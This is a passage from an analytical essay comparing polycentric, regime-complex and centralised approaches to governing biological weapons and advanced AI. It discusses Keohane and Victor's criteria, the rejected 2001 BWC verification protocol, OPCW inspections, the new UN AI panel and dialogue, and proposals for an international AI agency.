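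A central authority would face the same obstacles. International inspectors also have to distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, and they can enter only where governments let them. An AI agency would find models just as hard to understand. If its members gave it little money and no right of access, it could end up like the ministries that took over forests they could not patrol.

This reply is a good argument against the idea that centralisation alone would solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence that many centres will solve it. A government that expects to gain from secret weapons, or a company that expects to win a race, weighs its own gains against its own losses, so a large common benefit does not by itself determine what it does. Small steps also take time, and Ostrom warned that users may not adapt quickly enough to a sudden shock.

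The findings probably transfer best where many people outside the violator's control can see part of what is happening. This is the case when a lone attacker orders DNA from a commercial supplier, or when a company's customers, testers and employees can compare what they know. The findings transfer badly to a state that controls its own laboratories, or to a developer whose government wants the work kept secret. In those cases someone outside the group has to collect the evidence and handle the dispute, tasks that Ostrom herself assigned to larger institutions.

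## The case for a regime complex with a coordinating core

Supporters of the middle position agree with Elinor Ostrom that some tasks need larger institutions, but they do not expect governments to create one institution with power over all the others. They want a regime complex organised around a core body that brings the others together, supplies information and gives them common rules to refer to, but cannot command them. Their argument, which comes from climate policy, is that such a complex can do better than any comprehensive treaty governments would actually sign, if it meets certain conditions.

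### What the climate negotiations showed

Keohane and Victor concede that a comprehensive regime would probably be better than a regime complex if it were legitimate, adaptable and effective. But they think any comprehensive treaty with a chance of adoption would resemble the Kyoto Protocol, which had little effect on most countries and created expectations that hindered later reform. They therefore warn against comparing existing regime complexes with hypothetical comprehensive regimes.

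Part of their case is that a single regime becomes a monopoly that is hard to repair. Under Kyoto, the Clean Development Mechanism gave tradable credits for projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. Governments struggled to fix this inside the UN process, where the pressure was for more credits rather than better ones. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the countries with emission targets so that it could trade in carbon markets, but the treaty's procedures kept it out. For years the UN climate convention had no formal voting rules, because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, later listed slowness among the risks of a central AI body.

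Keohane and Victor expect two advantages from a looser arrangement. It is flexible across issues because different groups of states can sign different agreements. It can adapt over time because each part can change at its own speed and governments can try several approaches when nobody knows which will work. They suggest, for example, that governments could set up carbon markets with stricter rules than the UN's and make buyers liable for worthless credits, so that markets would compete on quality. This was a forecast, and they acknowledge that competition between forums could produce gridlock or a race to the bottom.

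They also describe ways to change a state's incentives without a world authority. Governments may cut soot because it harms their own citizens, and slow global warming as a side effect. A few countries can watch each other and retaliate against cheating, as the parties to the North Pacific fur seal treaty did. States can also deny rule-breakers something they value. After the 1973 convention on pollution from ships and its 1978 protocol took effect, ships that did not comply could lose access to major ports, and compliance rose sharply.

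The climate argument applies only partly to weapons and AI. A group of states that cuts its emissions does some good even if others refuse to join. Keohane and Victor point out that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet poses the opposite problem, because a few states, or even one, could try it and the difficulty is to stop them. Biological weapons and dangerous AI models are more like this case. A club of careful states reduces the number of possible offenders, but its members remain exposed to an offender outside it. Flexible membership is therefore worth less in these fields than in climate policy.

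### Six conditions

Keohane and Victor's six criteria for judging a regime complex are:

- **Coherence:** the parts are compatible and reinforce each other.
- **Accountability:** states, non-governmental organisations and the public can hold the participants to standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not.
- **Effectiveness:** the rules are appropriate and participants comply with them reasonably well.
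- **Determinacy:** anyone can readily find out what the rules require.
- **Sustainability:** each part is stable enough that only a large shock would destroy the arrangement or change it fundamentally.
- **Epistemic quality:** the rules are consistent with scientific knowledge, the people who manage them are accountable, and participants can revise both the rules and the terms of accountability.

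The climate regime complex of 1997–2008 did badly on all six criteria. Countries without binding targets competed economically with countries that had them, which damaged coherence and made others less willing to accept limits. Neither the convention nor the protocol had a credible way to secure compliance. In the published 2011 version of their article, Keohane and Victor saw "little reason for optimism" that the emerging complex would cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees. They defend the regime complex as better than the available alternatives, but do not claim that it solves the problem.

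The criteria have no weights and no pass mark, so two careful people could apply them to the same institutions and disagree. The criteria are still more useful than a general preference for a single institution or for many, because they show what would have to improve.

Keohane and Victor describe the core most clearly in a short summary, where they suggest that the UN climate convention could act as an umbrella by providing a legal framework, developing information and hosting negotiations. It would not direct the other bodies.

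### Two ways to get order without hierarchy

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe orchestration in *International Regulation Without International Government* (2010). An international organisation often has no authority over the companies or laboratories it wants to influence, but it can offer money, information, a meeting place or public endorsement to other bodies with similar aims. Those bodies then work with the companies or laboratories directly. The organisation has to find suitable partners, and they are free to leave.

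In public health, for example, the World Health Organization maintains the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which includes over 250 technical institutions and networks (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). The organisation cannot order a university laboratory to send staff to an epidemic, but when a country needs help, it can ask the network's members for experts and coordinate those who volunteer.

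The other method is deference, in which one institution accepts another's rules or findings. In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), Tyler Pratt examined more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations that work on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to focus their rule-making on separate parts of the issue. This suggests that deference can produce a division of labour without anyone assigning tasks. Pratt also found that organisations use deference to accommodate powerful states, so the resulting order may not be neutral.

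The Financial Action Task Force shows how far deference can go. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering and later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It is an informal body that sets standards and classifies countries by whether they follow them. Banks tend to reduce their business with countries on its blacklist. Klein and Patrick note that the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since accepted its standards. In 2005, the Council urged all states to implement them.

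Both methods work best on participants who want something the system can offer or withhold. A laboratory may value taking part in an international response, and a country usually needs access to foreign banks. AI and biosecurity already have mild forms of deference, such as European law's use of the OECD's definition of an AI system, but nothing in either field has consequences comparable to those of the financial blacklist.

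### Two proposals for AI

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single institution had faded. They divided the work of governing AI into four functions and asked which existing institutions might serve as models for each:

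- **Scientific understanding.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research without recommending policies, which helps governments with different views to accept its findings. But its main reports take six to seven years, which is too slow for AI. Klein and Patrick suggested separate panels for separate questions and a clearing house for information on recent advances.
- **Standards.** The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits whether states apply them. AI affects too many sectors for one such agency, so Klein and Patrick wanted existing bodies to develop rules for their own fields. A smaller club could set higher standards and rate countries in the way the financial task force does.
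- **Access and benefits.** One model is Gavi, a partnership that makes vaccines more affordable for poor countries. Another is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promises civilian technology to states that accept safeguards. If Western countries attached strict conditions to AI, recipients might turn to China.
- **Collective security.** Klein and Patrick doubted that the IAEA could be copied, since nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, while most AI inputs other than advanced chips spread easily. They thought codes of conduct, crisis hotlines and early-warning systems were more realistic.

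They admit that no authority has both the capacity and the legitimacy to orchestrate all this. To keep the parts compatible, they want countries to negotiate shared principles at the outset. Yet they also expect universal agreements on AI to be no stronger than the most reluctant participant will accept. Their plan's coherence therefore depends on principles they expect to be weak.

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues reached a similar position in *Global AI Governance* (2024). They saw a promising but weak regime complex and three obstacles to anything stronger: competition between states over AI, international institutions that work badly, and disagreement about priorities. They recommended coordinating existing institutions better and increasing their capacity, rather than creating an ambitious new organisation. They hoped that changes in one area would reinforce changes in others.

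Klein and Patrick begin with the tasks that need doing, while Roberts and colleagues begin with existing institutions. The second approach is easier to start, but it may leave out tasks that no existing body performs. Neither approach explains why governments that compete over AI would give the institutions much more money or authority.

### What the United Nations has built since

The UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI are the beginnings of a core. The General Assembly gave them their powers in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote that August.

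The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or employer. They analyse existing research and produce one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. They can also write briefs on particular themes. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary.

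Neither body can inspect a developer, issue binding standards or punish anyone. Their work excludes military AI, and their secretariat must rely on existing UN resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. Their future is unsettled because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference during a review at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

The panel completed its first report in only three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports the experts' warnings that AI capabilities are outpacing scientific understanding and that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable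 new models. The panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, which WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) describes as "fragmented, inconsistent" and rarely tested for effectiveness. A fuller report is due in 2027.

A shared assessment helps governments that cannot produce their own. But the panel has no right to examine unreleased models, so its knowledge of the most advanced systems depends largely on what developers and testing institutes disclose. Klein and Patrick anticipated this and argued that a scientific body would need standing arrangements with the companies.

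The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. A core that answers to governments may therefore spend much of its effort on access to AI, even if outside experts worry more about the dangers of AI.

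The meeting ended with a general call for inclusive and collaborative governance. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, who called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible". The second dialogue, in New York in 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to reach common understandings about priorities, which will feed into the later review.

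Other centres continued to appear around the UN bodies:

- In July the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and technology executives. Its mandate covers access, trust and digital divides, and it does not regulate.
- China and the United States agreed in September to hold their own dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* gives November as the planned date for the first talks, and reports that China also wants a central role for the UN.
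- In October, as Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) reports, China invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed.

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted closer cooperation to produce comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. He also said that a UN-supported capacity-building network had grown to 27 centres and that he had proposed a fund for this work.

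Of Klein and Patrick's four functions, science now has a dedicated UN body, access has a growing network, and standards remain scattered. Much of the security work falls outside the UN dialogue, which cannot address military AI, and the two leading powers have begun to discuss some of it between themselves. The UN has only partly followed the advice of Roberts and colleagues, since it created new bodies without giving them new funding.

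### Biology and AI on the six criteria

The ratings below are judgements about each complex as a whole, and each rests on the reason that seems most important.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Medium: the main bodies serve one ban, but states dispute whether export controls breach the promise of peaceful exchange | Low: the UN panel found the existing frameworks inconsistent |
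| Accountability | Low: a permanent member of the Security Council can veto the response to a complaint | Low: developers can rewrite their own safety commitments |
| Effectiveness | Unknown: without verification, nobody can measure compliance | Unknown: few people have tested whether the frameworks work |
| Determinacy | Medium: the ban on weapons is clear, but its line between defensive and offensive research depends on purpose | Low: many principles use broad words such as "trustworthy" |
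| Sustainability | High: the BWC survived the failure of the verification talks in 2001 | Low: the UN panel and dialogue face a review of their future within a few years |
| Epistemic quality | Low: many states do not submit their yearly reports | Medium: an independent panel now reviews the evidence every year |

Biology's regime complex does better than AI's on coherence, determinacy and sustainability, largely because it has an agreed prohibition at its centre. AI's does better on epistemic quality, the only area where its new core already makes a difference. Neither complex meets enough of Keohane and Victor's conditions for their argument to clearly support it.

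Some low ratings matter less than others. Keohane and Victor valued determinacy and sustainability partly because companies need to know the rules before they invest in power plants that will last for decades. AI changes much faster, and rules fixed for that long could do harm. A high rating for sustainability can also be misleading, since a treaty may last because it requires little. Weak accountability is a more serious problem in both fields. If nobody can hold a government or a developer to its promises, clear and consistent rules may have little effect on those most willing to break them.

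### When a major power refuses

The main objection to the middle position is that a core without authority cannot correct a major power. According to the UN panel's first report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. If the panel published evidence that a leading American or Chinese model was unsafe, and that country's government disagreed, the dialogue could discuss the evidence and its co-chairs could mention it in their summary. Orchestration would not help much, because the UN's partners could not enter the developer's laboratory against the government's wishes. Other institutions might defer to the panel's findings, but that would not oblige the government to do so.

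Exclusion could be a stronger tool. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Macron's proposal resembles the rule that kept polluting ships out of ports. But a country that relies on American or Chinese models would lose much more by banning them than by turning away a ship. Sceptics doubt that institutional design can restrain powerful states at all.

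Defenders of the regime complex reply that no available alternative could correct a major power either. The United States and China would have to consent before an international agency could inspect their AI laboratories, and either could later withdraw or stop cooperating. Even the Security Council, which has legal authority, cannot act against a permanent member that uses its veto. A new agency could avoid the veto only if the major powers agreed to give it up.

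This reply is persuasive about what governments would accept today, but it does not show that a regime complex would be adequate, and it could become an excuse for not seeking anything stronger. Keohane and Victor thought the UN climate convention might still grow into a comprehensive regime if the main states came to want similar things. For AI, a core that already has shared evidence and a regular meeting could make such a change easier, but the United States and China would still largely decide whether it happened.

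## The case for one strong institution

A coordinating core has no authority over governments or developers, so it depends on their cooperation. Supporters of centralisation would give one institution that authority. Centralisation is the degree to which coordination, oversight and rules on an issue lie with a single institution, so it can be partial. World trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

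Centralisers expect a single institution to have more influence over states and to give everyone the same rules. They also expect participation to cost less, which matters most to poor states and civil society groups that cannot send people to dozens of meetings. Finally, one institution can be made responsible for checking compliance across the whole issue. In biology, states report on their laws under Resolution 1540 and outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, while the Australia Group coordinates export controls. None of these arrangements makes anyone responsible for finding out whether a state is hiding a weapons programme.

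### Lessons from trade and the environment

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international institutions to assess centralisation. They found that political power, efficiency and participation favour it, while slowness, brittleness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules count against it. The effects on forum shopping and policy coordination depend on how the institution is designed. A version published that December, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), added security regimes and found a similar balance of advantages and disadvantages.

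The WTO is their main example of political power. Its rules, such as the requirement to treat all members equally, became the basis of international trade. It also influenced environmental negotiators, who avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. No comparable authority oversees environmental agreements, and they sometimes work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment that dealt with this.

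The WTO example also suggests that an institution with a strong mandate on one subject can discourage action on another. A central AI body set up mainly to promote access to the technology might similarly discourage safety rules.

The environmental record clearly supports the argument that one central institution costs less than several. With several, states have to send delegates to separate meetings, report to separate bodies and pay for secretariats that duplicate each other's work. In AI, the organisations also compete for the same scarce technical experts. Cihon and colleagues warned that companies will find it easier to shape the rules if they can afford to attend every meeting and their critics cannot.

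The first argument against centralisation is that international institutions take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks also slowed as more countries joined. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. Negotiations over new technologies tend to be especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest or know much more about the subject, and both are true of AI.

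A central institution may also be hard to change. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. Lobbyists can also concentrate their efforts on a single body, and critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. But a loose network can be captured too, because powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum.

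The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules is harder to design around. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected opposition in the US Senate, so they chose national pledges with few legal obligations, which the president could accept without Senate approval. The United States later withdrew anyway. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central AI body would probably have to either restrict its membership to keep its rules strict or weaken them to attract everyone. Neither choice suits a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

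Forum shopping and coordination could favor either a central institution or several separate ones. A well-designed central body can stop states from taking an issue wherever they expect to win, but changing forums sometimes breaks a deadlock, as when campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN forum and obtained a ban elsewhere. Separate institutions can also come together without a plan, as the postwar trade agreement and many smaller trade deals eventually did in the WTO, though this took decades.

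### How a central body could make things worse

Cihon and colleagues warned that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". If a central AI body did little but survived, governments could point to it whenever someone proposed a better one. If it failed publicly, it could discredit later proposals. In a fragmented system, all the institutions would have to fail at once to cause a similar collapse.

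Early choices also tend to last. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol copied the use of targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators had taken it from an earlier treaty on air pollution. A first AI treaty could likewise set a pattern for later ones before anyone knew whether the pattern worked.

Their argument assumes that the existing fragments do some good. If they do not, a weak central body wastes time and money but displaces very little. It also assumes that governments would find the central body harder to reform than to build, but regular renegotiation, expiry dates or separate modules could make reform easier. Cihon and colleagues thought a modular organisation might be desirable and did not regard brittleness as an inherent weakness of centralisation.

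Since they expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, they proposed monitoring it in three areas:

- **Conflict:** how far the rules and goals of different AI bodies contradict each other.
- **Coordination:** whether the bodies work together and reinforce each other's rules.
- **Catalyst:** whether they act on their own initiative to fill gaps, such as the lack of clear international law on AI-enabled cyber warfare.

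Researchers would survey experts, map the links between institutions, and use language-processing software to look for contradictions in the institutions' documents. The OECD's AI observatory or a coordinating board of UN agencies could then review the results regularly, and governments could decide whether to centralise further.

Later work covers parts of this, notably Geith's tracking of AI institutions and the 2025 mapping of their functions. But counting institutions does not show whether their rules conflict or they fill gaps. The UN's scientific panel came closer when it described existing frameworks as inconsistent and rarely tested, though that was a single assessment rather than a regular review. The original scheme also lacks a threshold, so supporters and opponents of centralisation could read the same results as proof that they were right.

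### What the rejected protocol would have required

Biology offers a more concrete test, because governments spent six and a half years designing a central body to oversee it. In 1991 the parties to the BWC asked a group of experts to identify possible verification measures. The experts identified and evaluated 21, which they thought could build confidence in compliance if combined (Krasny 2024, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. The negotiators were instructed to find measures that covered all relevant facilities and were reliable, cost-effective and as non-intrusive as possible (reproduced in Dando and Whitby 2025).

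In March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes that text in detail.

States would first have declared any offensive weapons programmes they had run between 1946 and joining the BWC, and any defensive programmes from the previous ten years. They would then have declared each year their current defence work, laboratories with the highest containment level, vaccine plants above certain limits, and specified work with listed organisms and toxins. A state that was a year late with its first declaration, or six months late with a later one, would have lost access to other states' declarations, and further penalties could have followed.

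An international secretariat would have checked these declarations and made up to 120 visits a year. Between 60 and 90 of these would have been to facilities chosen at random, with no more than seven in any one country. Most of the rest would have helped states that asked for assistance. During a random visit, the host government would have decided how much of the building and its records the visitors could see.

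A state that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation, and a council of 51 members would have voted on the request. If a state alleged a biological weapons attack on its own territory, investigators would have gone there unless three-quarters of the members voting objected. They could have entered a suspect facility only if a majority voted in favour. The final report would have gone to all the parties if it found a violation.

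No single state could have vetoed an investigation under the protocol, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block the response to a complaint under the BWC. But the state under investigation would still have made the final decision on how much access to give, so the proposed body was less intrusive than its formal powers suggest.

### Why the United States said no

More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not accept it, even with changes. The talks then collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported for the Arms Control Association. Some states later took parts of the problem to other forums.

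Mahley gave his reasons in a statement published by a State Department office as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). He mainly argued that the negotiators had copied a system designed for chemical weapons. Only a limited number of plants make the main ingredients of those weapons, and the toxic, corrosive materials require recognisable equipment. Inspectors can therefore list the plants and visit them regularly, and a plant missing from the list is suspicious in itself.

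By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work under some conditions. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, if not tens of thousands, and that they changed often. The protocol would have covered a small, nearly arbitrary selection of them, with visits to a random sample of those. Most visits would have gone to countries with large biology industries, which were the least likely to be building weapons.

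He also objected that visits would put at risk the secrets of private companies and of the US biodefence programme, the largest of any participant. A hostile government or a competitor could also damage a firm with an unfounded accusation. Some delegations wanted states that joined the protocol to give up separate export controls, which the United States refused to do. This dispute suggests that the talks would have been in difficulty even without the American decision.

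Supporters of the protocol gave a much lower figure. Pearson and colleagues cite European estimates that a typical European country would declare tens of facilities, whereas Britain had declared more than 550 chemical plants under the chemical weapons treaty. Mahley counted every place where a state could make a weapon, while supporters counted only the places that the protocol selected as most relevant. Both figures could be right, and the dispute was about whether a cheating state would use a declared facility.

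Suppose a country had 50 facilities open to random visits and received the maximum of seven a year. Each would have a 14 per cent chance of a visit in one year and about a 53 per cent chance over five. Those odds might deter a government from hiding weapons work in a declared laboratory. But an undeclared laboratory would never receive a random visit, and investigators could go there only if someone suspected it first.

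Before Mahley spoke, Pearson and colleagues had argued that inspectors do not have to see everything. They compared the task to a jigsaw, in which a few pieces can show whether the rest belong to the same picture. A secret programme needs staff, money, equipment and materials, and may leave inconsistencies between a state's declarations, its purchases and what visitors see. This is a plausible answer to Mahley's argument about small samples, but it works only if someone has access to several kinds of evidence and the duty to compare them, which is a point in favour of a central body.

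### What chemical weapons inspectors can do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the chemical weapons treaty, shows what such a duty involves. The treaty's rules in the OPCW's *A. Declarations* require a member to declare the total quantity of each chemical weapon agent it holds. For every storage site, the member must also provide the exact location with coordinates, an inventory and a diagram that marks the bunkers. Inspectors can then compare the declaration with what they find. The treaty also requires members to destroy the weapons and the plants that made them.

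The table draws on comparisons by Pearson and colleagues.

| Task | Chemical weapons treaty | Rejected BWC protocol | BWC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compulsory | Compulsory, with penalties for lateness | Yearly reports that many states do not submit |
| Routine checks | Inspections of relevant chemical plants | Up to 120 visits a year | None |
| Suspicion about a particular site | Challenge inspection | Investigation if a majority of the council agrees | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council |
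| Alleged use | Investigation | Investigation | Possible investigation by the UN Secretary-General |
| Export rules | Transfer controls | Guidelines and yearly reports on some equipment | No agreed procedure |

The lack of routine checks probably matters more than the lack of investigations, which Pearson and colleagues expected to be highly political and extremely rare under any system. Without routine visits, every inspection follows an accusation and becomes a diplomatic crisis. Regular visits give inspectors experience of normal work, and a government can accept one without appearing to be under suspicion.

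Even with the OPCW's powers, a biological body would know less than the OPCW does. Chemical inspectors can check quantities against records. Krasny notes that this kind of accounting is of limited use in biology, where a laboratory can grow a large amount of an organism from a small sample. Biological inspectors would also have to judge what a government intends, since the BWC permits work with dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes.

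### The 2025 proposals for checking compliance

Governments have since taken up verification again in a working group whose mandate includes compliance, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025). *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) sets out a plan intended to inform the group's discussions. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific unions and academies, published the plan.

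Zakaria and Naik treat verification as continuous assessment rather than a yes-or-no test. They think lists of dangerous organisms give a false sense of security, because scientists can now modify apparently harmless ones. A designated BWC body would watch for signs of weapons work, such as unusual outbreaks or purchases of laboratory equipment. It would combine states' yearly reports with public information and the data states already submit under Resolution 1540 and the health regulations.

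Most of this checking would be done remotely, through satellite images, trade data and published research. The body would use more intrusive methods, such as portable DNA sequencing during a visit, when the evidence justified them. States would choose among methods by comparing how much each one deters cheating with how much it costs.

The body would then place each state on a five-step scale:

1. **Fully compliant:** the state meets all the requirements.
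2. **Substantial compliance:** it reports, but some of its measures are inadequate.
3. **Satisfactory compliance:** its measures are inadequate in every category, but they improve each year.
4. **Unsatisfactory compliance:** its measures are inadequate and do not improve.
5. **Incomplete compliance:** it does not report.

States with low ratings could get help, and states could appeal their ratings. A state that stayed at the fourth step for more than five years despite help might face closer review and visits.

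These ratings are a sensible way to distinguish a poor country that lacks trained inspectors from one that ignores its obligations. They are much less useful against a capable government that cheats. It could pass good laws, submit complete reports and earn the top rating while hiding a weapons programme. Zakaria and Naik describe the top rating as a sign of responsible behaviour, and say that only an investigation of an outbreak can demonstrate a violation. Under that rule, a hidden stockpile might not be ruled a violation until someone released it.

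They also leave open who would receive evidence of a violation and how states would impose penalties. The 2001 protocol specified in detail who would receive such evidence, and its council could vote to send investigators. The newer plan has better sources of information but weaker means of acting on it.

Some of those sources have risks of their own. Giordano (2025) reports in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that the United States has moved towards using AI to monitor compliance with the BWC. He calls this promising, but warns that people could modify the same algorithms to evade the treaty and mislead the monitors. He suggests that if full inspections remain politically difficult, states could start with voluntary visits by experts from other countries and a permanent technical team to assess disputed laboratories. Governments would have to reveal less than under full inspections,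 but a state with something to hide could decline a visit.

### An agency for advanced AI

In 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency that would have had stronger powers than any existing AI body. It would have covered projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could have inspected systems, required audits, tested whether developers met safety standards, and restricted how they deployed and secured their models. The founders wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks and leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries.

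Such a narrow mandate addresses the objection that AI is too varied for one regulator. Cihon and colleagues similarly suggested that a central body could cover only a few high-risk uses, or the computing hardware that many uses share. This body would not have to replace the rules for medical software or self-driving cars.

Mahley's argument about chemical plants implies that an inspectorate needs sites that are few, recognisable and suspicious if undeclared. Data centres large enough to train the most capable models probably meet this test better than biological laboratories do, because they need large amounts of power and specialised chips. An agency that monitored computing power could therefore start from a reasonably complete list of sites.

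Inspecting a building would not reveal what the models inside it can do, so the proposed agency would also have needed to test the models. A computing threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold. Unlike a chemical plant, a finished model is easy to copy, so inspectors would have to reach a developer before its model leaked.

The agency's staff would also see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. In 2001, American officials refused to accept that risk for drug companies and biodefence laboratories when they saw little benefit. They would probably ask for much stronger protection for AI models with military uses.

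### Slow talks and reluctant powers

Even an agency that could inspect AI effectively might arrive too late. The protocol talks lasted six and a half years without producing an agreement, and AI could change completely in that time. Centralisers can reply that a treaty does not have to set technical details permanently. The BWC's ban is broad enough to cover organisms unknown in 1972. The protocol would have let its members revise the list of organisms and change the number of visits with experience. An AI agency could update its thresholds and tests in the same way.

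That deals with change after an agency exists, but not with the wait to create one. One way to shorten the wait is a framework convention, the subject of *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), in which states agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later. The UN climate convention took this route, and its first major protocol, Kyoto, shows that early agreement on principles does not guarantee strong rules. But refusing to centralise did not save time in biology. More than two decades after the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed, the looser arrangement still has no verification system.

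More evidence supports the objection that leading states would stay out. The United States ended the protocol talks although nearly everyone else wanted to continue. When Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, American opposition stopped it at the G7 and the talks moved to the OECD. Cihon and colleagues point out that the WTO, the main success story for centralisation, had explicit American support, so it may have reflected American power rather than created a new authority. According to the 2025 Council on Foreign Relations commentary, broad multilateral rules on AI may take a long time.

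Other states could have gone ahead without the United States. The protocol would have entered into force once 65 states from different regions had ratified it, and its drafters deliberately gave no single state the power to prevent this. The members could have built up an inspectorate and let the United States join later, but until then inspectors would have had no right to visit the country with the largest biodefence programme. An AI agency without the United States and China would be worse off, because most of the computing power it was supposed to monitor would be outside its reach.

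Still, the United States did not reject all central inspection in 2001. In the same statement, Mahley said that his government strongly supported the chemical weapons treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, both of which involve inspections. He objected to a system that he thought would expose American secrets and reveal little about anyone else. Washington and Beijing would make a similar calculation about an AI agency. Each would have to believe that inspectors could tell it something important about the other's models that its own intelligence services could not, without exposing its own secrets.

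## Whether a choice of forums mainly serves powerful states

After the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001, it kept working against biological weapons in forums that suited it better. Some scholars think that when many institutions deal with the same issue, strong states usually use whichever one helps them, and weaker states have to accept the result. If so, the flexibility that supporters of regime complexes value is available mostly to a few governments.

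### How fragmentation can favour the strong

Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states deliberately keep international law fragmented because this preserves their dominance at a time when open hierarchy looks illegitimate. They reject the idea that competition among international institutions works like a healthy market.

In their account, fragmentation hurts weaker states mainly by making it harder for them to act together. For example, poor countries may want affordable vaccines while rich countries want samples of new viruses. If one body handles both subjects, poor countries can offer samples in return for vaccines. If separate bodies handle health, patents and trade, poor countries have less to offer in each and must build a new coalition every time. Overlapping rules also make reform harder, because a reformer has to win in several forums.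 And because nobody seems to have designed the whole system, strong states avoid blame for its faults.

Benvenisti and Downs describe four strategies that produce this result:

- States make many narrow agreements, each with its own subject.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings.
- They give the officials and bodies that run a treaty very little authority.
- They threaten to leave a regime, or switch to another one.

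Weaker states formally agree to the resulting rules. But Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, repeat a comparison by the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to the consent people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system.

In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, Drezner (2009) stresses that following many institutions at once takes resources that a large government has and a small one often lacks. When rules conflict, a well-advised government also has a better chance of finding one that excuses what it wants to do. Drezner cautions, however, that the effects of complexity on powerful actors "remain open to debate".

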